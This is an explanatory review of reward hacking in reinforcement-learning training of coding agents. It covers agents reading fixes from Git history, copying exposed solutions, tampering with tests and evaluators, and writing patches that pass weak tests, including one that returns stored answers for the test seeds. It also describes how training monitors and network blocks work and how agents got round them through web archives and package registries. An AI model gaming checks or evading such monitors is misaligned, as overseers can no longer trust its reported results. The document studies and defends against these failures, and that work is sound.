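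Poolside discovered that its agent had been reading the fixes in the repository's history after a reinforcement learning run for its Laguna M.1 model gained 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. The result looked suspicious because the score of about 64 percent would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its results on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way.

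The model's behaviour evidently changed during training, so the finding concerns training as well as evaluation. But Adams and colleagues do not say whether the training tasks had the same leak. If they did, training would have rewarded the search directly. Otherwise, the model may have found the benchmark's answers because it had become better at exploring repositories in general. The same uncertainty applies to Jain's comparison, where newer Claude models may retrieve more fixes because they were trained on leaky tasks or because they are better at using search tools.

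### From 5 to 99 percent in 200 steps

Liu and colleagues have direct evidence from one training run, in which they left the Git history unpruned for a nine-billion-parameter model. At step 10, about 5 percent of rollouts used a Git command that reached past the base commit. By step 200, 99 percent did. Searching this way raised average reward by 0.30, on a scale where a patch that passes the tests earns 1. They call it the dominant reward hack on that set of tasks.

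Group-based methods like GRPO strongly reinforce a rare success on a hard task, which could explain how the search spread. Liu and colleagues' full-size runs used eight rollouts per task. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of searching in each rollout, about a third of such groups will contain at least one search.

This was a single run, with no matching run on pruned repositories. Liu and colleagues report the share of rollouts that searched the history, but a rollout that searches doesn't necessarily find the fix or copy it. Searches were also most common late in the run, when the model may have been better at the tasks anyway, so the 0.30 may include some ordinary learning if it compares rollouts from different stages of training.

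Still, the rise is too large for the model's behavior before training to explain. In the evaluation audit, Liu and colleagues found that a model of this size was much less likely to exploit the leaks than the 27-billion-parameter one. A weak initial tendency seems to have been enough for training to strengthen.

Developers could also miss the leak. In Arctic-SWE's main runs, the training software permanently removes a task from the training set once all eight rollouts in a group solve it. If the history were open, eight copied fixes would count as solutions, and the software would remove the task before the model had ever solved it on its own.

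A benchmark's developers can fairly easily correct an inflated score by closing the leak and running the evaluation again. However, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to retrieve answers needs retraining.

### Copied code in CodeWorld

Zhang and colleagues, at Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained a model on several kinds of task at once. In one part of their training data, CodeWorld, the agent has to build a software feature from a written specification, often across several files. They made these tasks by adapting the pipeline behind a benchmark called FeatureBench.

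In both the benchmark and the training set, agents recovered solutions from build folders, source copies, package archives and caches instead of writing the code themselves. In one early training run, agents used exposed solutions in 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld trajectories and 42.84 percent of the rewarded ones.

These two figures show how much the shortcut paid. Write *h* for a trajectory that used exposed code, *n* for one that did not, and *r* for a reward. By Bayes' rule,

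$$\frac{P(r \mid h)}{P(r \mid n)} = \frac{0.4284 / 0.1233}{0.5716 / 0.8767} \approx 5.3$$

A trajectory that used exposed code was thus about five times as likely to earn the reward as one that did not. The tasks that exposed code may also have been easier, which could explain part of the difference. The calculation also implies that at most 29 percent of all trajectories earned a reward, even if every copied solution passed.

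CodeWorld's difficulty probably made the leak more harmful. Zhang and colleagues screened the tasks with another model, which failed all eight attempts on more than 80 percent of them. On such tasks, a copied solution may be the only success in its group of attempts.

Their method of choosing tasks could strengthen the effect. It reserves 20 percent of the sampling for tasks the model has never solved and 60 percent for tasks it has solved at least once, favouring those it solves about a quarter of the time. This helps the model consolidate a skill it has only begun to learn. But if the model first solves a hard task by copying, the task moves into the second group and the model gets more chances to copy.

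Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering. Their figures show that training rewarded copied code, but because the figures cover one run as a whole, they don't show whether copying increased over time, as history search did in Arctic-SWE. The researchers also report no comparison between models trained with and without the leak.

### Pruning and sealing

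To prune a repository, Liu and colleagues detach the working copy from its branch, delete every ref and remove the links to remote copies. They then erase Git's log of earlier positions and run its garbage collector, which deletes commits that nothing points to. The commits from before the bug survive because the base commit still points back to them, so an agent can look up why somebody wrote a line of code, as a developer would.

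Liu and colleagues let these steps fail without stopping the rollout, so that a slow cleanup does not ruin it. But a failure can then go unnoticed. One earlier run had gone 240 steps before they discovered that the pruning was missing. Their software now checks that the resulting repository has no refs and no remotes.

Cursor's method is simpler and removes more. It deletes the whole history, starts a new one with a single commit, and restores the original only for scoring. CAIS does much the same but keeps the original in a hidden folder inside the agent's container, where an agent that searched the disk thoroughly might find it.

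Network access is harder to block. CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses through a settings file in the container, but an agent with administrator rights could presumably edit that file. Poolside also tried blocking GitHub. This worked fairly well for SWE-bench tasks, but agents then looked in web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another site that hosts code. Not all of these attempts succeeded.

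Liu and colleagues enforce the block outside the container, where the agent can't change it, and deny all direct outgoing traffic. Agents can still install packages through a controlled connection, as they can in Cursor's sealed environment. They may still be able to get the solution this way, since a package registry may offer a later release of the same project with the bug fixed. Jain describes Cursor's version as a best-effort control.

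Sealing can also make a task impossible to grade. In nine of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the tests contact a website, so they time out offline even if the patch is correct. In training, such tests would reject every patch. Liu and colleagues excluded these nine tasks and eight others with unrelated defects. Snowflake also cautions that its scores are lower than those others measured without these controls, which makes the results hard to compare.

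### What the Qwen team's monitor watches

The Qwen Team had already taken most of these precautions when it ran the fullest published experiment on the problem. Besides pruning later commits, it had disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it. *The Verification Horizon* describes what a model called Qwen-Turbo still did on the training tasks. An automated reviewer read the trajectories and labelled seven kinds of suspicious behaviour:

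| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Writing a patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving solution artifacts | 4.32% | 72.34% |
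| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |

The model still searched the history in a fifth of its rollouts, but those rollouts passed slightly less often than average. In Arctic-SWE's unpruned run, searching had been associated with a large gain in reward. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that pruning removed most of the benefit of searching. Searching may not have caused the lower pass rate, because an agent may search more when a task is hard.

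Agents rarely retrieved solution artifacts, but the rollouts in which they did had a pass rate 12 points above average. Looking up an external fix had a small positive association with passing. Because these behaviours depend on how the agent chooses to gather information, the Qwen Team concluded that cleaning the environment in advance could not fully eliminate them. The team therefore built a monitor to watch the agent during training.

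The monitor records each rollout's commands, network connections, Git operations, opened and edited files, and final patch. It compares these with a list of high-risk patterns, such as searching for the original pull request, opening the project's later changes, querying commit identifiers or visiting a GitHub page that shows the merged patch. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the information that might leak and how to respond.

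If a rollout matches a pattern, the training software penalizes individual tokens. Unlike GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same credit, this penalty can in principle discourage the step that opened the answer more than the other steps.

At regular intervals during training, the team samples recent rollouts, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and another agent checks them for new shortcuts. If a shortcut recurs, the team adds it to the list before the next round.

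### Fewer passes, more clean passes

The team compared Qwen-Turbo trained with the monitor against a version trained without it. The raw pass rate is the share of attempts that pass the tests, including those the monitor flagged. The clean resolved rate counts only attempts that pass without triggering the monitor.

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Raw pass rate | Flagged passes | Clean resolved rate |
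|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 77.84% | 41.35% | 36.49% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 65.68% | 0.70% | 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 74.49% | 23.76% | 50.73% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 67.17% | 0.84% | 66.33% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 54.04% | 20.61% | 33.43% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.40% | 0.13% | 50.27% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the raw pass rate fell from 77.8 percent without the monitor to 65.7 percent with it. The clean resolved rate, which excludes passing attempts that triggered the monitor, rose from 36.5 to 65.0 percent. Anyone who looked only at the raw pass rate, the usual benchmark score, would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

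The same problem developed during the training runs. Without the monitor, the raw pass rate could stay high while the clean rate dropped sharply late in the run, but the clean rate held up when the monitor was used.

The 28.5-point rise in the clean resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified came entirely from having more attempts without a flag, so it does not show an equal gain in the ability to fix bugs. The clean resolved rate is the share of attempts without a flag multiplied by the pass rate among them. Without the monitor, 48.5 percent of attempts had no flag, and 75.2 percent of those passed. With it, 97.9 percent had no flag, and 66.4 percent of those passed.

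The lower pass rate among those attempts doesn't show that the model became less able, either. Without the monitor, the agent may have solved the easy tasks by itself and looked up solutions to the hard ones, which would leave mostly easy tasks in the clean group. Some of the flagged attempts would probably also have succeeded without the shortcut, as Jain's comparison suggests for Opus 4.8, so counting them all as failures makes the unmonitored model look less capable than it is. Testing both models in a sealed environment would give a better comparison of their abilities.

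The result is also partly circular, because the monitor used to train the model also defines what counts as clean. A model could learn to avoid the listed patterns but use an unlisted shortcut, and still get a high clean score. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but they rely on another model to detect the new shortcut.

The fall in the raw pass rate is some evidence that the model didn't replace all its old shortcuts with equally effective hidden ones. If it had, the rate should have stayed near 78 percent. The figures would fit a smaller number of undetected shortcuts just as well as none.

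### Legitimate search and copying

The monitor's patterns also depend on a judgement about which kinds of search are acceptable. Developers read a project's history and search the web every day. If they find that a later version already fixes the bug, they should usually use that fix. Training that penalises every search could produce an agent that refuses to do so, which would make it less useful.

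Poolside's examples show that individual cases can be hard to judge. In a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task to reconstruct an image-rendering program, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and used it for inspiration. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. In another task, an agent had to extract a player's moves from a video of the game *Zork I*, but searched the web for a list of the moves instead. That may give a user the right answer, but it bypasses the video analysis that the task was meant to test.

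One attempt that Poolside lists as a hack is debatable. An agent fixing a bug in the astronomy library Astropy tried to download a release that it described as much older, to see how a function had worked before recent changes. Developers do the same when they suspect a recent change caused a bug. Whether this was copying depends on whether the older version already contained the answer, which a monitor can't determine from the download command alone.

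Clearer instructions make some of these cases easier to judge. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts that forbade using online solutions to the specific task or code copied from other branches or logs. The model that had been reading the fixes did so less often, but it didn't stop. They argue that the sentence is still useful because it is fairer to penalise an agent for breaking a rule it was given.

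Jain advises deciding first which ability an evaluation should measure, then restricting access to match. Training on old bugs is usually meant to teach the model to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which have no merged patch to look up. This favours blocking the answer and leaving the tools available. Pruning a repository's history can do that by removing the later commits and keeping the earlier ones. On the web, the answer may be on any number of pages, so builders have to choose between blocking useful material and relying on a monitor to recognise the fix when the agent opens it.

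## 2026, how often training rewards accept wrong fixes

Hiding the solution stops an agent from copying it, but weak tests can still reward a fix that doesn't work. Two audits in 2026 measured how common this is in training sets. Liu and colleagues found that for 30 percent of tasks, the tests would accept a wrong fix. Rajan examined fixes that had passed the tests in three training sets and judged 2 to 7 percent of them wrong. The results are compatible because the first is a share of tasks and the second a share of rewarded fixes.

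### Wrong patches written on purpose

Liu and colleagues collected 21,099 Python tasks, of which 10,909 came from Scale-SWE, 6,584 from SWE-rebench V2 and 3,606 from R2E-Gym. They first repeated the fail-to-pass check without a language model. They also recorded which assertions (test lines that compare a result with an expected one) failed on the broken code and passed on the gold patch.

This left 17,861 tasks. Some of the other 3,238 had no container image or would not run reliably, but in 1,652 the gold patch did not make the required tests pass. These sets' builders had already applied the same kind of check, so a task that works on one setup may fail on another.

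An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B then examined each remaining task. It had the gold patch, the tests, the record of assertions and a command line, and it answered three questions in order:

1. Does the gold patch fix the issue?
2. Do the tests check what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state everything that the tests demand?

To answer the second question, the agent wrote new patches and graded them with the same program that computes the reward in training. Some were plausible but wrong, such as a patch that repairs only the case the user reported. If a wrong patch earned the full reward, the tests were too loose. Others were correct but worked differently from the gold patch, and if one of these earned no reward, the tests were too strict.

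Snowflake illustrates the problem with an issue from Amaranth, a Python library for designing hardware. Python 3.11 had renamed a class from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, and the issue asked Amaranth to do the same. The agent's wrong patch added one line, `EnumType = EnumMeta`, which makes the new name available but leaves the class with its old one. It passed all 20 tests. A real rename passed too, so the tests didn't distinguish the correct fix from the wrong one.

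The alias is a fairly mild error, since code that imports the new name would run. A worse error passed in a task from the image library Pillow, whose function for inverting images crashed on pure black-and-white images. The test calls the function on such an image but doesn't check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned the full reward.

| Result of the audit | Tasks | Share of 17,861 |
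|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong patch | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct patch | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 885 | 5.0% |
| Gold patch does not fully fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Issue omits behaviour that the tests require | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| No fault found | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Error in the audit | 56 | 0.3% |

The 1,233 tasks in the fifth row have reasonable tests but incomplete instructions. One comes from Cookiecutter, a program that creates new projects from templates. According to the issue, Cookiecutter should not delete existing files when a hook, a small script that runs during project creation, fails. Two of the three required tests check that files are also kept when the template contains an undefined variable. An agent that fixes exactly what the issue describes passes only one test and gets no reward. For tasks like this, Liu and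 colleagues had the agent add the missing requirement to the issue.

Each task appears in only one row. Another 307 tasks had loose tests, but the audit counted them under gold patches that fail to fix the issue. Including them would raise the share of tasks with loose tests to 31.7 percent.

Earlier quality filters mostly missed loose tests because they relied on reading the issue, the tests and the gold patch. A reader can see that a test requires a function name the issue never mentions, but will find it much harder to predict which wrong patches the test would accept, because nobody has written those patches yet.

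The rewards in this audit come from running code, but the agent classified which patches were wrong, and nobody independently re-ran its experiments. When Liu and colleagues later used the same model to strengthen the loose tests, it reclassified 281 of the 5,351 as not weak. Removing those would lower the rate to 28.4 percent. The rate could also be too low, because the agent may have missed wrong patches that some of the remaining tests would accept. The "weak" label does seem to identify a real fault, since a model trained with the strengthened tests did better on other tasks than one trained with the originals.

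### Patches that had already passed

Rajan first published an audit of test suites in June 2026, and the November 2026 version also covers training data. The largest sample comes from the 5,016 passing attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that SWE-smith used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model learned by imitating these attempts, not by reinforcement learning, but the tests still acted as a reward because they determined which attempts it learned from.

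Rajan recovered the final patch from 3,973 of these attempts, and 280 of those patches were the same as the gold patch. From the rest, Rajan took one patch per task in 12 repositories and got a usable result for 873 of them.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a probe to compare each patch with the gold patch. The probe was a short program that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs, and Claude marked which of those inputs the issue described. Rajan ran the probe twice with the gold patch, dropped any input whose results differed, and then ran it with the model's patch.

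The two patches gave different results on at least one input in 530 cases (60.7 percent). In 169 cases (19.4 percent), they differed on an input that the issue described. Some differences are harmless, such as returning the same items in another order, so Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 cases using the issue, both patches and the probe results. It classified 60 patches as wrong (6.9 percent of all cases), 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear.

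The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.4 to 8.7 percent. It accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and flagged 32 more. The rate is 6.4 percent counting only patches that both models called wrong and 10.5 percent counting patches that either called wrong, so the choice of reviewer matters about as much as sampling error.

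One of the wrong patches checked for the random number seeds that the tests used and returned stored answers from a table. The code would not work with any other seed. The model must have known the seeds to write this, so it looks like a deliberate trick. Another patch repaired part of a login system based on OAuth, a standard for giving apps access to accounts, but left out the checks that a request uses an encrypted connection and an approved signature method. This could be an oversight, but it would make the login system less secure. SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from both patches.

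The twelve repositories are a small part of SWE-smith's 123 or more, and Rajan did not choose them at random. A second pass over the remaining attempts, using probes from a cheaper model and a stricter review, brought the total to 324 wrong fixes, or 6.5 percent of all 5,016 attempts, so the first sample doesn't seem to have been unusually bad.

Rajan used the same method on attempts that had trained an R2E-Gym model. With one of the wrong patches, a website still sent a cookie to all its subdomains even when the developer had switched that off, which was the bug the task was supposed to fix. The third sample used tasks from SWE-rebench V2 and came from Open-SWE-Traces, a collection of attempts published by NVIDIA.

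| Training data | Patches checked | Repositories | Judged wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 12 | 6.9% | 5.4–8.7% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5 | 5.4% | 3.7–7.7% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | up to 229 | 2.3% | 1.2–4.4% |

Rajan doesn't give an interval for R2E-Gym, but the formula that reproduces the other two gives the one in the table.

The lower rate for Open-SWE-Traces may come partly from a stricter rule. A patch counted as wrong there only if two models flagged it and a further review confirmed the error. Another eight patches had only one flag, and if all eight were wrong, the rate would be 4.4 percent. The table therefore doesn't show that SWE-rebench V2 has better tests than the other two sets.

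### From hackable tasks to wrong rewards

Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks in a training set are hackable, meaning their tests would accept some wrong patch. A model submits one passing patch per task, and a fifth of its patches on the hackable tasks are wrong. Six of the 100 rewarded patches are then wrong, even though 30 tasks are hackable.

Unlike the share of hackable tasks, the share of wrong rewards depends on what the model usually writes, so it can rise during training even if the tests stay the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not been trained against SWE-smith's tests when it wrote the patches in Rajan's main sample. If half of a model's passing patches on the 30 hackable tasks were wrong after reinforcement learning, instead of a fifth, 15 of the 100 rewards would be wrong.

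Rajan measured how often DeepSWE, the benchmark that Datacurve published in 2026, accepts wrong patches, both when a model submits them deliberately and in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5.5, instructed to pass the tests with wrong patches, succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8 percent. Among 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted in ordinary use, Rajan's review confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent.

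Other audits have found much higher shares of wrong patches among those that pass. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, a study led from the chip company AMD, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of a selection of SWE-Gym tasks eight times, without telling it to cheat. They had already removed or repaired tasks whose tests they found to reject correct fixes. They judged 26.1 percent of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed to be wrong. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had accepted at least one wrong patch.

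Two differences could explain why this rate is about four times Rajan's. A nine-billion-parameter model probably makes more mistakes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues also counted identical patches only once, which raises the share of wrong ones if the model repeats its correct fixes more often than its mistakes.

The two audits also define a wrong patch differently. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if two language models rejected it and a script showed that it changed behaviour the gold patch had not changed. For example, one pandas patch passed every test but ignored the `into` option, which had worked before.

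Rajan's review would miss many errors of this kind because it covered only the 169 patches that differed on an input described in the issue. No reviewer judged another 361 patches that differed only on other inputs. The rule that Zhang and colleagues used misses a different kind of error, in which a patch breaks nothing but repairs only part of the bug. A count that included both kinds would be higher than Rajan's.

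Two of the study's authors also checked 15 of the patches that it counted as wrong. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12. If those proportions held for the rest, the rate would fall from 26 percent to between 17 and 21 percent. This adjustment is rough because it relies on only 15 patches, but the adjusted rate is still well above Rajan's.

Benchmark patches give a similar result. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 19.78 percent of previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. At the high end, Rajan cites an audit called TestJack that rejected 43.5 percent of passing DeepSWE attempts. Rajan's own review of the same benchmark had confirmed 0.9 percent as wrong.

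Rajan's 2 to 7 percent is therefore best treated as a minimum. It includes only patches that gave a wrong result in a situation the issue described, and only when a probe happened to test that situation.

### Two attackers, the same tests

The share of hackable tasks varies just as much with the method. Rajan tested 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from Astropy and Django. The attacker was a language model given the issue, the tests for the fix and a 30-line excerpt from the gold patch, and told not to reproduce that patch. It could propose up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

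Rajan compared each passing patch with the gold patch, first by text and then with a probe. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch on any input.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Difference on an input in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

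All three rows used the same tests, so the newer model more than doubled the rate by being better at finding gaps in them. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. With the excerpt, 35 of the 49 tasks (71 percent) were hackable in at least one run. Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter model to find wrong patches in training tasks, and a stronger model would probably have found more than 30 percent.

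These attackers had advantages over a model in training, which normally sees neither the hidden tests nor the gold patch. The middle column also includes patches that differ from the gold patch in harmless ways. The right-hand column is stricter, but its rate still more than doubles between the two attackers.

Some of the exploits were plainly wrong. A Django function was supposed to return whatever binary data the database held, but the attacker's version always returned the test's example value, "memoryview". An Astropy patch checked its caller's name and applied the fix only if the caller was one of two particular tests.

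Other passing patches were not exploits. In the first version of the audit, Rajan reported a rate of 28.6 percent for Sonnet 4, or 14 tasks. On three of those, the only patches that passed were the gold fix. This happened more often when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the excerpt, in 28 of its 91 passing patches. For a small bug, the correct repair is often the easiest way to pass the tests, even for a model trying to avoid it. An audit that counts every passing "attack" as an exploit will therefore overstate the problem.

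Rajan also checked whether ordinary agents do better on hackable tasks, using results from 134 systems submitted to SWE-bench. Their average solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Much of this gap seems to reflect which tasks the attacker could pass at all, rather than weak tests inflating scores, because it can hack only tasks that it can pass in some way. The gap between all the tasks it had passed and the rest was almost the same, at 27.1 points. After combining three runs of the attacker and adjusting for this, Rajan found a modest remaining effect of hackability.

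### Correct fixes that earn nothing

The tests also reject correct fixes. In a task from Microsoft's Azure Linux agent, the help text left out one of the program's options. The developer who added it also changed the `usage()` function to return the text instead of printing it, and the test checks what the function returns. The auditing agent only added the option to the printed text. Users would have seen the correct help, but the patch received no reward. Liu and colleagues put 17.6 percent of their tasks in this category.

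*The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that the Qwen researchers built to find such tasks. The agent explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then judges whether the issue is clear and whether the tests match it. The researchers run the agent several times and take the majority verdict.

Their examples include an issue that consists of the words "do-while loop", although the tests also require two operators it doesn't mention. Another issue refers the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. A third task requires an output message with a misspelled word, so an agent that spells it correctly fails.

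The researchers compared the agent's verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. In its best setting for matching tests to issues, the agent scored 81 out of 100 on matching and 91 on clarity. Matching is harder because the agent has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

They then had a Qwen3-Turbo model attempt SWE-rebench tasks several times each. Low-quality tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks it never solved than of the tasks it often solved.

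Zhang and colleagues measured how often the tests in SWE-Gym reject fixes that follow the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged those that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged assertion, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch in the relevant detail, then ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55 percent, the tests rejected such a fix. In about half of these cases, the tests required behaviour that wasn't requested in the issue. In others, they required unstated function names, exact wording or arbitrary design choices.

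In their sample of the original SWE-Gym tasks, 74 percent of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts had this fault, compared with 20 percent of those it solved sometimes but not always.

The difference remained among tasks with the same number of fail-to-pass tests, so it probably isn't just because unsolved tasks come from larger pull requests, which are harder to complete and have more tests that can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues also added the missing requirement to the issue in some tasks and let the model try again. It solved these tasks 2.1 more times in eight attempts, on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, one added sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. This is good evidence that missing information, and not just the difficulty of the bugs, caused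 many of the failures.

The 55 percent figure is less certain. Two authors independently read 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts. They agreed in 33 cases that neither the issue nor the code determined what the assertion required. These included all eight assertions from never-solved tasks but only 25 of the 37 from tasks the model sometimes solved. The automated audit may therefore have flagged too many solvable tasks, which would make the true difference between the two groups even larger.

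Liu and colleagues found comparable problems less often. They labeled a total of 29.5 percent of their tasks as having overly strict tests, irrelevant tests or incomplete issues. But they studied different training sets and gave each task only one label, so a task with both loose and strict tests might count only as loose. Zhang and colleagues counted a task if even one assertion rejected a reasonable fix.

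### Old flaws and new ones

Some of these flaws come from the pull requests, and others from how builders turned code into tasks. The three sets that Liu and colleagues audited help distinguish the two kinds, because their issue texts have different origins.

| Training set | Author of the issue text | Tests accept a wrong patch | Tests reject a correct patch or check something else |
|---|---|---|---|
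| SWE-rebench V2 | GitHub users | 21.8% | 35.2% |
| R2E-Gym | Language model | 28.1% | 8.8% |
| Scale-SWE | Language model | 35.5% | 20.5% |

The Amaranth, Cookiecutter and Azure tasks all come from SWE-rebench V2, so they inherited their flaws from users' issues and developers' tests. Two of the nine wrong patches in Open-SWE-Traces have a similar origin. The original pull request combined the fix with unrelated work, and the tests covered only that work, so a model could ignore the issue and still earn the reward.

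In R2E-Gym and Scale-SWE, a language model wrote the issue after the tests existed. This seems to prevent many of the mismatches that make correct patches fail. Liu and colleagues rewrote the issue in 11.8 percent of the Scale-SWE tasks they kept, compared with 26.6 percent for SWE-rebench V2. But writing the issue from the tests doesn't make the tests check more, and both sets had a higher share of loose tasks than SWE-rebench V2. The sets also differ in their projects and in the number of tests per task, so the way the issues were written may not explain all of these differences.

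It is still unclear whether generated tests accept more wrong fixes than developers' tests do. R2E-Gym contains both kinds, and the audit doesn't report them separately. Liu and colleagues describe Scale-SWE's tests in one place as written by people for pull requests and in another as written by an agent, so its 35.5 percent can't be attributed to either source.

SWE-smith injects bugs into existing projects and checks fixes with the projects' own tests, so any gaps in those tests come from the original projects. The injected bugs add a new risk because the people who wrote the tests had never considered them. One model's fix to a registry passed the tests even though it loaded only 400 of the required 589 lexers, the components that split source code into its parts.

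Another flaw is that the language model that wrote SWE-smith's issues sometimes described behaviour that differed from the gold code's. In 15 of the 91 cases that Rajan's reviewer called harmless, the solving model's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold code did. The tests accepted both versions, but a stricter test based on the gold code would have rejected the patch that matched the issue.

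## 2025 and 2026, what flawed rewards do to a model's ability

A grader can make mistakes and still teach a model to write better code, provided that correct answers pass more often than wrong ones. Suppose a correct answer passes with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected reward of

$$R = pt + (1 - p)f = f + p(t - f)$$

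If *t* is greater than *f*, the expected reward rises with *p*, so training pushes the model towards being right more often.

A grader with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Under this grader, a model that is right 30 percent of the time receives an average reward of 0.41, and one that is right 60 percent of the time receives 0.62. A perfect grader would give them 0.30 and 0.60. The flawed grader gives both models too much reward, but it still gives the better model more, by 0.21 instead of 0.30.

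By this argument, grading errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. The argument holds as long as *f* stays fixed while the model learns, which is roughly true of random errors but not of errors the model can learn to cause.

### Random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what the same condition means for GRPO. On average, a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by (*t* − *f*)/*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the model that is right 30 percent of the time, this gap is 0.7/0.49, or about 1.42, compared with 2.18 under a perfect grader.

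Their equations predict that wrong answers die out if *t* is greater than *f* and take over if *t* is smaller. If the two are equal, the model drifts without improving. As long as *t* is greater than *f*, errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The prediction assumes that the model sometimes solves the task. When Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors, training began to make the model worse at the predicted point.

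Real training runs have a limited budget, so slower learning usually means a lower final score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives figures from the same experiment. The model scored 20.8 when the rewards had no errors. With *t* − *f* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each, and reversed every test result for some groups of rollouts. With up to 20 percent of groups reversed, the held-out score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score from error-free training. At 30 percent it was 2 points lower, and from 40 percent it dropped sharply. These estimates are imprecise. At 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence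 interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

Reversing the rewards of a whole group is a mild error because it only changes the sign of each advantage. If this happens to one group in five, the four correct groups outweigh it, and 60 percent of the signal remains on average. Errors in individual rollouts did more damage because they distort the comparison within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards of 10 percent of individual rollouts, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10 percent of groups lowered it only to 0.891.

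How well training tolerates wrong rewards also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions in a mathematics training set. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a standard test; with correct rewards it reached 75.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, although *t* − *f* was then 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst.

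The MBPP experiment redrew its errors each time the model attempted a task, so no particular wrong answer could keep earning rewards. A weak test, by contrast, accepts the same wrong patch every time. Plesner and colleagues say their artificial errors do not represent persistent blind spots of this kind.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

The value of *f* is an average over the wrong answers the model currently writes, and training changes those answers. Suppose a model answers correctly in 30 percent of attempts, makes ordinary mistakes that always fail in 69 percent, and uses a trick that always passes in 1 percent. Then *f* is 0.01/0.70, about 0.014, and the grader looks almost perfect. But if correct answers pass only 90 percent of the time, they earn 0.9 on average, while the trick earns 1.0. The model would get the most reward by using the trick every time, and then *f* would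 be 1 and *t* − *f* would be −0.1.

Training can still teach a model the trick even if correct answers always pass. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model, when several correct solutions earn the same reward, training converges on the one that was most common at the start. A wrong patch that always passes would earn the same reward as a correct one. On a hard task where the wrong patch starts out more common than the real fix, training would therefore converge on the wrong patch.

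Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by building known errors into a grader for arithmetic problems. In one set of runs, the grader also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6 percent without the error, 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6 percent when it was "python".

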